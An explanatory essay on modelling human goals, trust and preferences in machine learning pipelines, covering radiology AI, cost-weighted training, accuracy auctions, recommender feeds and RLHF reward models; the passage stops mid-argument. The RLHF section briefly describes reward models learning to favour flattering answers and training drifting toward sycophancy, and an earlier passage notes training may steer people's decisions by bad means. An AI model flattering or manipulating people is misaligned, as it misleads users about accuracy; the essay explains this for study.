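# Modelling human goals, behaviour and trust inside machine learning pipelines

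## Where people enter a machine learning pipeline and what is assumed about them

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, to build a program that tells healthy lungs from diseased ones, engineers collect many X-rays with known diagnoses, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses. Engineers call the stages of this work a pipeline. They choose an objective, collect data, and then train, test and deploy the program.

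People produce the examples a machine learning pipeline learns from, grade its outputs, decide whether to act on them, and form new habits once the system is in use. Every pipeline therefore contains some description of how people behave, even if nobody wrote it down. A human model is any such description, explicit or learned, of how people choose, judge, rely on advice or react. The usual model is easy to miss because it is so simple. It assumes that what people do shows what they want, and that they follow the advice they get.

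### An X-ray system from objective to deployment

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that advises doctors on whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A model, the function f, takes an image x and returns a probability of pneumonia. A post-processing rule then turns that probability into advice, for instance by flagging the image if the probability exceeds 1 percent. That threshold makes sense if a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which is the ratio in the paper's example. Somebody has to choose the ratio, which could reflect the preferences of the doctors, the hospital that buys the system or the software company that builds it, and these may differ. So even at this first stage, the engineer needs a view of somebody's goal, meaning what a person is trying to bring about, as distinct from what they click, say or approve.

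Training adjusts the numbers inside f to reduce a loss function, a formula that measures the model's errors. A common loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave a probability of 0.1. The training program averages the loss over many images, changes the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats.

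A benchmark is a fixed test on examples that the engineers kept out of training, with a score that anyone can compare. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) examines eight chest X-ray models from the leaderboard of a large public competition. Their training set held 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, and the test used 500 others. The benchmark score depends on how well a model's output matches the diagnosis, and it would be the same if no doctor ever looked at that output.

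Now suppose the hospital also wants the system to draft the written report. Many different reports would serve equally well, and "better report" is hard to write as a formula. Here engineers reach for a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes that is meant to stand for what people want and that training pushes the system to maximise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets that score from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps:

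1. Developers train a language model that can follow requests.
2. They collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. The reward model gives any text a single number.
3. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known with the first ChatGPT. It is now one of several post-training methods, and developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. The second step of RLHF, training a reward model to score answers, needs a formula that links a person's choice between answers to their scores. That formula is itself a small model of human behaviour.

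### Five points of entry

| What people do | In the X-ray case | What the standard recipe assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Generate behavioural data | Radiologists' old reports supply the diagnoses for training | Behaviour reveals goals |
| Give ratings | Doctors pick the better of two draft reports | Ratings are unbiased |
| Act on outputs | A doctor treats the patient, or doesn't | People follow the output |
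| Trust or distrust the system | A doctor decides how hard to check a flag | Reliance is correct |
| Change after deployment | Doctors learn the system's quirks, or stop looking closely | People stay the same |

As behavioural data, a radiologist's report records only what the radiologist chose to write. A radiologist who writes that pneumonia "cannot be excluded" may be in doubt or may want protection from a lawsuit, and the two cases look identical in a training set. A model that fits such reports well learns the reporting habit along with the medicine. *Towards Behavior-Informed Machine Learning* (Ho, 2024) makes the general point that systems that draw on human data frequently reproduce human behavioural biases.

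Ratings have problems too, even though people give them on purpose. Raters disagree, and not only because some are careless. In the 2025 talk *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin traces much of the disagreement to differing viewpoints, in which case a single averaged score doesn't represent any particular person's view. Kirk adds, in *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, that the preferences people state often conflict with the ones their choices reveal.

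Systems that learn to write X-ray reports may use no ratings from doctors. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for this task has mostly meant training on pairs of better and worse reports. The two such systems the paper names build those pairs automatically, so the assumption about what doctors prefer is built into the program that creates the pairs.

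The other three entries in the table come after training, and hospital records show them fairly directly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a commercial tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The tool reads CT scans, not plain X-rays, but the doctor's position is the same. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious region. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at one health system. Radiologists agreed with the tool 97 percent of the time when it found no clot and 84 percent of the time when it flagged one. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all.

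The radiologists also rejected fewer of the flagged clots over time, 30 percent in the first year and 12 percent by the second. The vendor improved the interface over that period, but the core function stayed the same, so most of the drop probably came from changes in how the radiologists responded. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, because they count agreement with a wrong flag the same as agreement with a right one.

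The same records show why trust and reliance need separate names. Trust is a person's attitude, the expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does, whether that's following the output, checking it or overriding it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over the alerts. Those who hovered over about 8 percent of the alerts accepted 81 percent of the flagged clots, as did those who hovered over about 45 percent. The first group seems to have bypassed the tool and the second to have vetted it, so the same acceptance rate seems to reflect very different attitudes. A middle group, which hovered over 26 percent, accepted 91 percent. Neither the hover rates nor the acceptance rates measure whether reliance was appropriate, meaning that the person followed the system when it was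 right and overrode it when it was wrong.

Trust can also shift for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) reports interviews with designers who worked with a program that scores advertisements. One designer trusted the program more after borrowing elements from a benchmark design and seeing the score rise. Those elements raised the score, but they may not have improved the advertisement. Another designer lost all trust in the program when an image of the Earth exploding scored well in a campaign aimed at women.

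Beliefs about what machines are for also affect how people respond to AI. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people accept AI more readily in tasks framed as calculation or prediction than in healthcare or criminal justice. People could therefore treat two equally accurate systems quite differently because of how their tasks were described.

### The argument in symbols

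Let f(x) now stand for the finished advice, threshold included, and let y be the patient's true condition. Standard practice looks for the f that makes the average of this quantity small:

loss(f(x), y)

But the patient's fate depends on what the doctor decides. Write that decision as h(x, f(x), s), where h is the doctor's decision rule and s is the doctor's state: trust in the system, beliefs about it, fatigue, whatever came up in conversation with the patient. The quantity to make small is then the average of

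loss(h(x, f(x), s), y)

The two are equal if h(x, f(x), s) = f(x) for every image and every state. Standard practice assumes this by treating h as the identity, so the decision is always the same as the advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, make nearly the same argument in terms of causal inference. Their "automation benchmark" is the rule that would be best if every recommendation took effect directly, and they point out that designers often build this rule even when a person will make the decision. They split the value of a recommendation rule into two parts. The first is the value the recommendations would have if carried out as given, counting the person's unaided decision wherever the algorithm makes no recommendation. The second is the gain or loss from people doing something else.

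The second part can reverse a ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose system A gives the right advice on 90 of 100 images and system B on 85. A's ten errors are subtle, and the doctors miss all of them. Ten of B's fifteen errors are obvious, so the doctors overrule those ten and follow the rest of B's advice. Patients then get 90 right decisions with A and 95 with B, although a benchmark that scores f alone would rank A higher.

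When is it fine to ignore h? The clean case is full automation of a well-specified task. No person stands between output and outcome, the right answer is known, and the loss function prices errors correctly. A program that sorts parcels by postcode comes close. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), a study from Oulu in Finland, floated a medical version: if the AI reads an X-ray as normal, no radiologist writes a report unless the treating clinician asks for one. For those images h is very nearly the identity, and the model's own rate of missed disease is close to the number that matters. (People still enter through the diagnoses used to check it.)

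In a second, partly harmless case, doctors ignore the advice at random, equally often for every system and every image. The benchmark then gets the level of performance wrong but still ranks the systems correctly. The clot data don't fit this case, because overriding depended on the tool's output, who was reading the image and how long the tool had been in use.

Standard practice has a practical defence, because the first part of the McLaughlin–Spiess sum is comparatively easy to estimate from historical records. Estimating the second part requires observing how people respond, and the estimate doesn't transfer well between systems, because people interpret each recommendation in light of how the system behaves overall. For example, doctors who notice that a system flags almost everything will stop paying attention to its flags, so an h measured under the old system may be wrong for the new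 one. This mismatch between the human model a method assumes and how people actually behave is called misspecification. The identity is a misspecified human model in most hospitals, but a badly estimated replacement would also be misspecified and would take more work to produce.

The problem gets worse over time because today's advice changes tomorrow's s, as the falling rejection rate suggests. If the hospital retrains the model on reports that doctors wrote with its help, h leaks into y, and the model's old advice is treated as the correct answer.

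### Input, objective or test

An engineer who wants to do better than the identity has three places to put a human model.

Human judgement can enter the pipeline as an input. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* tests whether radiologists' readings add anything to the predictions of eight models, and looks for the groups of images where they do. The doctor's judgement is treated as further evidence, and a model of the human helps determine how much weight to give it. Correcting training labels for known reporting habits works the same way.

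The engineer can put h inside the loss and search for the f whose advice leads to the best decisions. This option comes closest to what the hospital wants, and it can change the design considerably. In McLaughlin and Spiess's formulation, for instance, the algorithm may do best by giving no recommendation on some cases. Putting h in the loss is also the riskiest option, because training favours whatever moves people's decisions in the scored direction, by good means or bad.

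The engineer can also leave training unchanged and include people in the test. In an experiment with 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays, researchers collected three kinds of answer for the same images: the AI's probability alone, the radiologist's probability from the image alone, and the radiologist's probability after seeing both. This allows an unusually direct comparison, because the loss of f and the loss of h can both be computed. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses the part of the dataset without clinical history, in which 159 radiologists made 4,770 readings, half of them with the AI's assessment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report, in summarising the original experiment, that the radiologists gave the AI's signal too little weight, so h was not the identity there either.

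People can also reverse a test's ranking of two systems by choosing where to use each one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two language models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can handle all of mathematics. The user then gives the first model only arithmetic questions, and it makes no errors. The second model gets questions of all three kinds and, if they are equally common, answers a third of them wrong. The paper also proves that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models where one matches or beats the other on every question,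 provided neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of human use would produce the reversal, and data would be needed to find out how common such patterns are.

Few evaluations check an AI system's forecast of how people will respond to an action it might take. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) audited evaluations of AI systems that deal with other agents and found only two primary ones that do. A high score for recognising a person's state or getting a good outcome doesn't show that a system can forecast people's responses.

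### Who has pressed the argument

In 2024 this complaint became the subject of dedicated workshops. In July, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference, argued that current methods rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about the meaning of feedback, and that alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) had mostly neglected the issue. The organisers of the second edition, at ICML (2025), listed some of these assumptions, including that a person acts rationally, that feedback is unbiased, and that everyone has similar opinions. In December 2024, NeurIPS's *Workshop on Behavioral Machine Learning* extended the criticism to any system that learns from human data. Its organisers, including Vafa and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, argued that such systems either leave the psychology behind the data unmodelled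 or model it very simply. In their view, the behavioural sciences have plenty to offer, but mostly in qualitative form, which still has to be turned into models that a computer can run. Mullainathan (2024), in *Misunderstandings*, a talk at the same workshop, addressed both ends of the pipeline, where algorithms misunderstand people and where people misunderstand algorithms.

Some research presented under the heading of modelling human feedback appears to be more about the training method than about the people who give the feedback. Judging by the titles in the programme, several 2025 posters at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* were about direct preference optimisation, a way of training on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

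## Putting human costs and benefits into the loss function

The most direct way to represent a human goal in training is to weight a model's errors by how much they harm people. The X-ray system described earlier applies its 99-to-1 cost ratio only after training, through the 1 percent threshold. The hospital could instead use cost-sensitive training, which builds the ratio into the loss function so that a missed pneumonia counts 99 times as much as a false alarm during training.

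The usual formula is the class-weighted loss, −w log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true diagnosis and w is a weight that multiplies the ordinary loss. The weight is 99 for images that show pneumonia and 1 for all others. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 for a patient without pneumonia and about 228 for a patient with it. Engineers can get much the same effect by including each pneumonia image 99 times in the training set.

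Researchers were already holding workshops on cost-sensitive learning in 2000. Autor and colleagues recount that Charles Elkan conjectured in 2001 that putting costs into training might make little difference compared with putting them into the final decision. In a 2022 comparison, Vanderschueren and colleagues found that including costs somewhere in the decision strategy mattered more than the stage at which they were included. Neither Elkan nor Vanderschueren's group suggested that weighted training might do harm.

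### Testing the aligned learning premise

Autor and colleagues tested the reasoning behind weighted training, which they call the aligned learning premise. The premise is that if people care more about some errors than others, training a model on those priorities should make it serve them better, because the priorities shape what the model learns.

They compared two regimes:

- **Weighted training** minimises the class-weighted loss from the start.
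- **Ex post weighting** minimises the ordinary loss. After training, the engineer multiplies each diagnosis's probability by its weight, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

The researchers scored both regimes by the weighted loss on held-out images. This should favour weighted training, which minimises the same loss.

The medical experiment used 91,324 chest X-rays from a public collection, each with a single label, and a 121-layer image network. The researchers gave the 99-to-1 weight to four conditions in turn: pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In a fifth version, they weighted every condition by the inverse of its frequency, a common remedy when some conditions are rare. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs,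 with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. This time they gave the extra weight to the hardest category, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

The table shows averages over five training runs per condition in each regime. The researchers scaled the weights so that a model using only class frequencies would have the same loss under both regimes. Classification utility scores one answer per image, crediting each correct answer with the weight of its class.

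| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
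| Inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in all seven conditions. In every condition except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. Each run's score is the best it reached at any point, measured on the test images, which makes both methods look slightly better than they are. That can't explain the ranking for pneumonia, because ex post weighting was ahead after every pass through the data.

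The gains in utility are less impressive. The 27 percent for cats is a large share of a very small loss, and utility barely changed. Utility did not improve for cardiomegaly or infiltration. This is expected, because a probability can get worse without changing the final answer. For a hospital that uses only the flag, the utility columns matter most, and there pneumonia improved by about 6 percent.

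The researchers also tried ordinary training with no adjustment afterwards, and on the weighted loss for pneumonia it did much worse than weighted training. So the weight of 99 does need to be applied, either during training or afterwards.

### Choosing and learning

Why would a model do worse on the very loss it was trained to reduce? Let q be the true probability of pneumonia given everything the model can tell from an image, and let p be the probability it reports. The average weighted loss for such images is

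−99 q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best report:

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

With more than two classes, each class's adjusted probability is still its original probability times its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. Ex post weighting makes the same adjustment after training.

| True probability q | Best weighted report p |
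|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

The weights do produce the right decision, because flagging every image with a weighted report above 0.5 is the same as flagging every image with a true probability above 1 percent. Autor and colleagues call this part of the job "choosing", which means deciding what to output given what the model has already learned.

The other part is learning the distinctions in the first place. A 20 percent chance of pneumonia and a 50 percent chance mean very different things to a doctor, but the outputs that minimise the weighted loss are 0.96 and 0.99. Suppose the two kinds of image are equally common and a half-trained model can't yet tell them apart, so it treats them all as 35 percent cases. Learning to separate them would lower the ordinary loss by about 0.051 per image. With the weights scaled to average 1 (1.98 and 0.02),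 it would lower the weighted loss by about 0.003, a seventeenth as much.

Training adjusts the model's parameters according to how steeply the loss falls. If a distinction hardly lowers the loss, the model may learn it late or never. Scaling up both weights in the loss by the same factor wouldn't help, because engineers would have to take smaller steps to keep training stable, and the shape of the loss would stay the same.

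The hospital flags both 20 percent and 50 percent cases, so telling them apart doesn't change that decision. But the visual features that separate them probably also help with cases near the 1 percent line, so a model that never learns them would do worse there too. The experiments don't test this link directly. They show only that the final weighted loss was higher.

A rival explanation from classical statistics is that unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is similar across all the data. Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because it implies that ordinary training should perform better even without the later adjustment, and ordinary training did not.

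The finding applies only to models that learn imperfectly, because a model that learned everything there was to learn would do equally well under either regime. The evidence comes from two families of image classification tasks. Earlier work by three of the four researchers, on classifying pneumonia as present or absent, found a statistically significant but small effect, which suggests that the problem grows with the number of classes. The researchers also concede that weighted training might be better where the first stages of learning are very easy, because the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly at extreme probabilities.

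### When preferences should enter

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when the same advice holds for any decision, whatever the costs. A predictor that gives some patients 0.2 percent and others 3 percent is more informative than one that gives everybody the average. In the paper's model, training needs more resources to produce these more varied predictions, including data, capacity and computation. Engineers also penalise extreme predictions to stop a model from memorising its examples. If cost weights reduce the benefit of varied predictions, training will produce less varied predictions.

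Suppose ordinary training sorts images into two equal piles, with true pneumonia rates of 0.2 and 3 percent. With a 1 percent threshold, the hospital flags only the second pile. Now suppose weighted training puts 36 percent of each group in the wrong pile. The piles then have rates of 1.2 and 2.0 percent, so the hospital has to flag every image. Changing the threshold later cannot undo this, because the piles are mixed.

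By Gans's theorem, when weights have this effect, ordinary training followed by a decision rule is at least as good as weighted training for every decision that rests on the probability. The theorem assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1 percent of the images given a 1 percent probability of pneumonia show it. Ordinary training also lets two hospitals with different cost ratios share one model and set different thresholds, whereas weighted training would need a new model for each ratio.

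The theorem's condition can fail. For the class-weighted loss, Gans shows that weighting reduces the return on information at every probability only if neither weight exceeds 1. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, the formula implies that weighting reduces the incentive to learn when the true probability is above 1 percent and increases it when the probability is below 1 percent. Pneumonia makes up only 0.3 percent of the X-ray training data, so many of those images probably have very low probabilities of pneumonia. Autor and colleagues used a different scale and many classes, which moves this threshold, but the two-class algebra alone doesn't guarantee that weighting will hurt for such a rare disease. The experiments therefore support adding costs late more strongly than the theorem does.

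Gans also describes a situation in which building the costs into training is better. The theorem assumes that the user can turn a probability into the right decision without effort, but a busy doctor who sees "3.1 percent" has to remember that the threshold is 1 percent and not 50. In the extended model, the user either ignores the tool or spends attention on it, and the attention required rises with the amount of information the tool provides. Weighted training is then better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses, or if doctors would ignore the probabilities but use the simpler output.

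Even in this exception, weighted training has the advantage only if nobody can redesign the display. Otherwise, as Gans points out, a designer can train on the ordinary loss and then show the doctor a recommendation or a few risk bands, which keeps the display simple without losing what the model learned. Gans applies similar reasoning to RLHF, and finds that building preferences into the model helps when the objective is stable and well measured but reduces flexibility when objectives vary.

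### Whose correct predictions count most

So far we have taken the cost ratio as given and used the same one for every patient. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that this is already a social choice. Ordinary accuracy is the average of a score that is 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. In economic terms, that average is a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much they benefit the group as a whole, and it treats every person as gaining equally from a correct prediction.

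Rosenfeld and Xu's alternative is to maximise the average of v for correct predictions, where v is what a correct prediction is worth to the person it concerns. When a model can't be right about everyone, the choice of model determines who gets correct predictions, so they treat accuracy as a scarce resource. They also allow a social planner, such as a government, to set further weights for groups it wants to favour.

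Only the user knows v, the value of a correct prediction to them. If a system simply asked, everyone would have a reason to name the highest possible number, and the answers would be useless. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, ICML 2026) proposes an auction instead. People whose data will train the model bid for a correct prediction, and the system trains a classifier with the bids as weights. Anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the smallest bid that would still have secured it, and everyone else pays nothing.

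Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 10 to you and any bid of 4 or more would secure it. You pay 4 whether you bid 10 or 50, and if you bid 3 you lose the correct prediction. If it took a bid of 12 to secure it, exaggerating would make you pay 12 for something worth 10. The argument relies on the paper's proof that raising a person's weight never turns that person's correct prediction into a wrong one.

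With common linear classifiers, few people end up paying, and the expected number stays below a fixed limit however large the training set becomes. Only people close to the boundary between the two predicted classes can change their own result by bidding. As the training set grows, more people fall near the boundary, but each bid moves it less, and the two effects cancel. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the few most similar examples, total payments can instead grow in proportion to the training set. People who use the finished model pay nothing in either case.

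A small example in the paper shows that equally accurate classifiers can produce different levels of welfare. A third of people are clearly negative, a third are clearly positive, and the rest are equally likely to be either. Accuracy is 83 percent however the classifier labels the uncertain third. But if a correct prediction is worth 3 to people with a positive label and 1 to the others, average welfare is about 1.83 when the classifier labels the uncertain third positive and 1.5 when it labels them negative.

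Sadi and colleagues simulated the values on New Jersey census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. When value depended on hours worked, training for welfare raised it by up to 5 percent with little loss of accuracy. When value depended on the label itself, training for welfare raised it by up to 23 percent but lowered accuracy by up to 21 percent. The second set-up is artificial, since anyone who knew their own value would also know their label.

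The auction explicitly models people as rational bidders who know what a correct prediction is worth. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that real people often fail to bid truthfully even when they know it is the best strategy. Bids also depend on what people can afford. A hospital could hardly ask patients to bid for a correct diagnosis, although the system could subsidise the payments.

### Where the proposals conflict

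After the auction, Sadi and colleagues train on a weighted loss, which looks like the practice that Autor and colleagues found inadequate. Whether the two conflict depends on what the weight applies to.

If the value is attached to the diagnosis, as the 99 is, a threshold can apply it after training, and the Autor result is directly relevant. The census experiment with label-based values is one such case. Its baseline was ordinary training with no later adjustment, so the 23 percent gain doesn't show that the values had to enter during training. Moving the threshold might have produced much of the same gain.

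The weight can instead depend on the person. For example, a correct answer might be worth 10 to one patient and 1 to another, where these values add no information about who is ill beyond what the X-ray shows. If the first patient has pneumonia with probability q, predicting pneumonia is worth 10q on average and predicting no pneumonia is worth 10(1 − q). The 10 cancels when we compare the two, so the better prediction is the more likely one, and no adjustment after training can make use of the value. The value matters only during training, when a model too simple to fit everyone has to fit some people less well than others. It matters less as models become more flexible.

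Rosenfeld and Xu and the auction paper mostly address which goal a system should serve, while Autor and colleagues and Gans mostly address the stage at which a known goal should enter. There is one real disagreement. Rosenfeld and Xu doubt that it will be enough to develop learning and policy separately and combine them later. They cite research on fairness in machine learning, which they say arose from the need to build social considerations into the learning objective. Autor and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same field, where several studies found it better to train an unconstrained predictor and adjust its decisions afterwards.

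When each diagnosis has a fixed cost and the model's probabilities are calibrated, the evidence favours adding the costs after training. Rosenfeld and Xu have the stronger case when people react to the system. In their example, a school trains a model on past students to predict who will benefit from extra tuition, then offers places based on its predictions. Some of the chosen students decline, leaving places empty, and others learn to look like good candidates. A threshold chosen after training, using the old data, would not account for either reaction.

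## Inferring goals from behaviour and ratings

A hospital can say that a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but most goals aren't stated as numbers. Few people could write a formula for how much they value a film, a news feed or a well-written answer. Developers therefore estimate that value from what people click and watch, or from which of two answers they prefer. Both methods depend on a human model that connects people's choices to their goals.

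### Predicting behaviour and serving goals

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner loves Doritos, eats any within reach, and has kept the habit under control by buying only a few small bags. Because the small bags empty quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

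They call a task an inversion problem when its goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn echo times into distances only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that knowledge, more echoes would not help. Similarly, more data on eating would improve the pantry's forecasts without showing what the owner wants to eat.

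Learning to read X-rays from radiologists' reports is an inversion problem too, and a report can differ from the radiologist's considered judgement for reasons other than cautious wording. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A radiologist may also feel that a positive X-ray is due after several clear ones in a row. To correct for tiredness, developers would need to know how long the radiologist had been working, but as far as the researchers know, developers typically don't collect that information.

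Economists call the wants that people's choices imply revealed preferences. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, contrasts these with normative preferences, which are what people rationally prefer. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows the algorithm recommends. The setting can also change what behaviour seems to reveal. Suppose people save more for retirement out of future raises than out of current pay. An algorithm trained under the first arrangement would infer that people like to save, and one trained under the second would infer that they don't.

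An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg's group describes, suggests that quick choices are an especially poor guide to what people want. The audit compared Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. People You May Know, which learns from slower decisions, didn't show the same pattern. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of a recommender.

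### Asking Twitter users what they want

An obvious remedy is to ask people directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

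Overall, participants rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The tweets chosen by the algorithm also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological list. Time on the site was therefore a poor measure of what users said they valued, at least for politics.

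Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. By contrast, the Facebook audit had found that, for race and religion, ranking by stated preferences reduced the bias towards people's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it.

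Choosing the less hostile tweet whenever two had the same rating could reduce hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. However, this adds a goal that the users hadn't stated.

The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covers only one moment, so it can't show whether a feed gradually changes what people want.

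Stated preferences also have a more basic limit, because people often can't explain why they prefer one thing to another. Morewedge and colleagues point this out and recommend using stated preferences alongside behaviour rather than in place of it.

### Turning choices into scores

A rater who compares two answers has at least stopped to consider them, so ratings should be closer than clicks to what people want on reflection. To turn the choices into scores, RLHF uses this formula:

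P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, or how much the rater values each answer, and P is the probability that the rater picks A. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how closely the rater's choices follow the rewards. If β is 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and if β is very large, the rater almost always picks the one with the higher reward.

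| β times the reward gap | Share of choices for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

The general assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βr). With two options, it gives the formula above, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive this formula from a model in which each rater has a fixed value for each answer, adds a separate random error to each value, and picks the answer with the higher total. The result is exactly this formula if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The model therefore allows only random mistakes that don't favour either answer.

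Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 73 percent of raters prefer answer A, the formula implies that β times the reward gap is about 1. The gap could be 1 with β at 1, or 10 with β at 0.1 if raters care a great deal but choose carelessly. Both possibilities fit the choices equally well, so developers usually fix β at 1.

Fixing β at the wrong value does little harm if the true β is the same for every comparison. All the rewards are then too large or too small by the same factor, and their order doesn't change. The error matters more when β varies. Suppose careful raters compare two medical answers, hurried raters compare two poems, and both groups split 73 to 27. The poems must differ more in value than the medical answers, because hurried raters need a larger difference to agree as often as careful ones. A reward model with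 a single β would give both pairs the same difference in reward.

Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer are worse than random ones. Suppose answer A is more accurate and worth 0.5 more than answer B, but B flatters the rater, and raters add 1.5 to the value of a flattering answer. They then choose as if B were better by 1. With β at 1, 73 percent of them pick B, and the reward model learns that B is better by 1. Asking ten times as many raters would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Using a different positive β wouldn't help either, because random error pulls the split towards 50–50 but can't give the worse answer a majority. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that flattery can become a stable outcome of training if the model can't distinguish approval from accuracy.

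### Bias or taste?

In the flattery example, I simply stipulated that the extra 1.5 was a bias.

Perhaps raters enjoy flattery, in which case B really is better for them by 1 and the reward model is right. Their choices would be the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and limitation. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The argument has four steps:

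1. Suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.
2. Pick any reward function at all. Some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply list the person's actions. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
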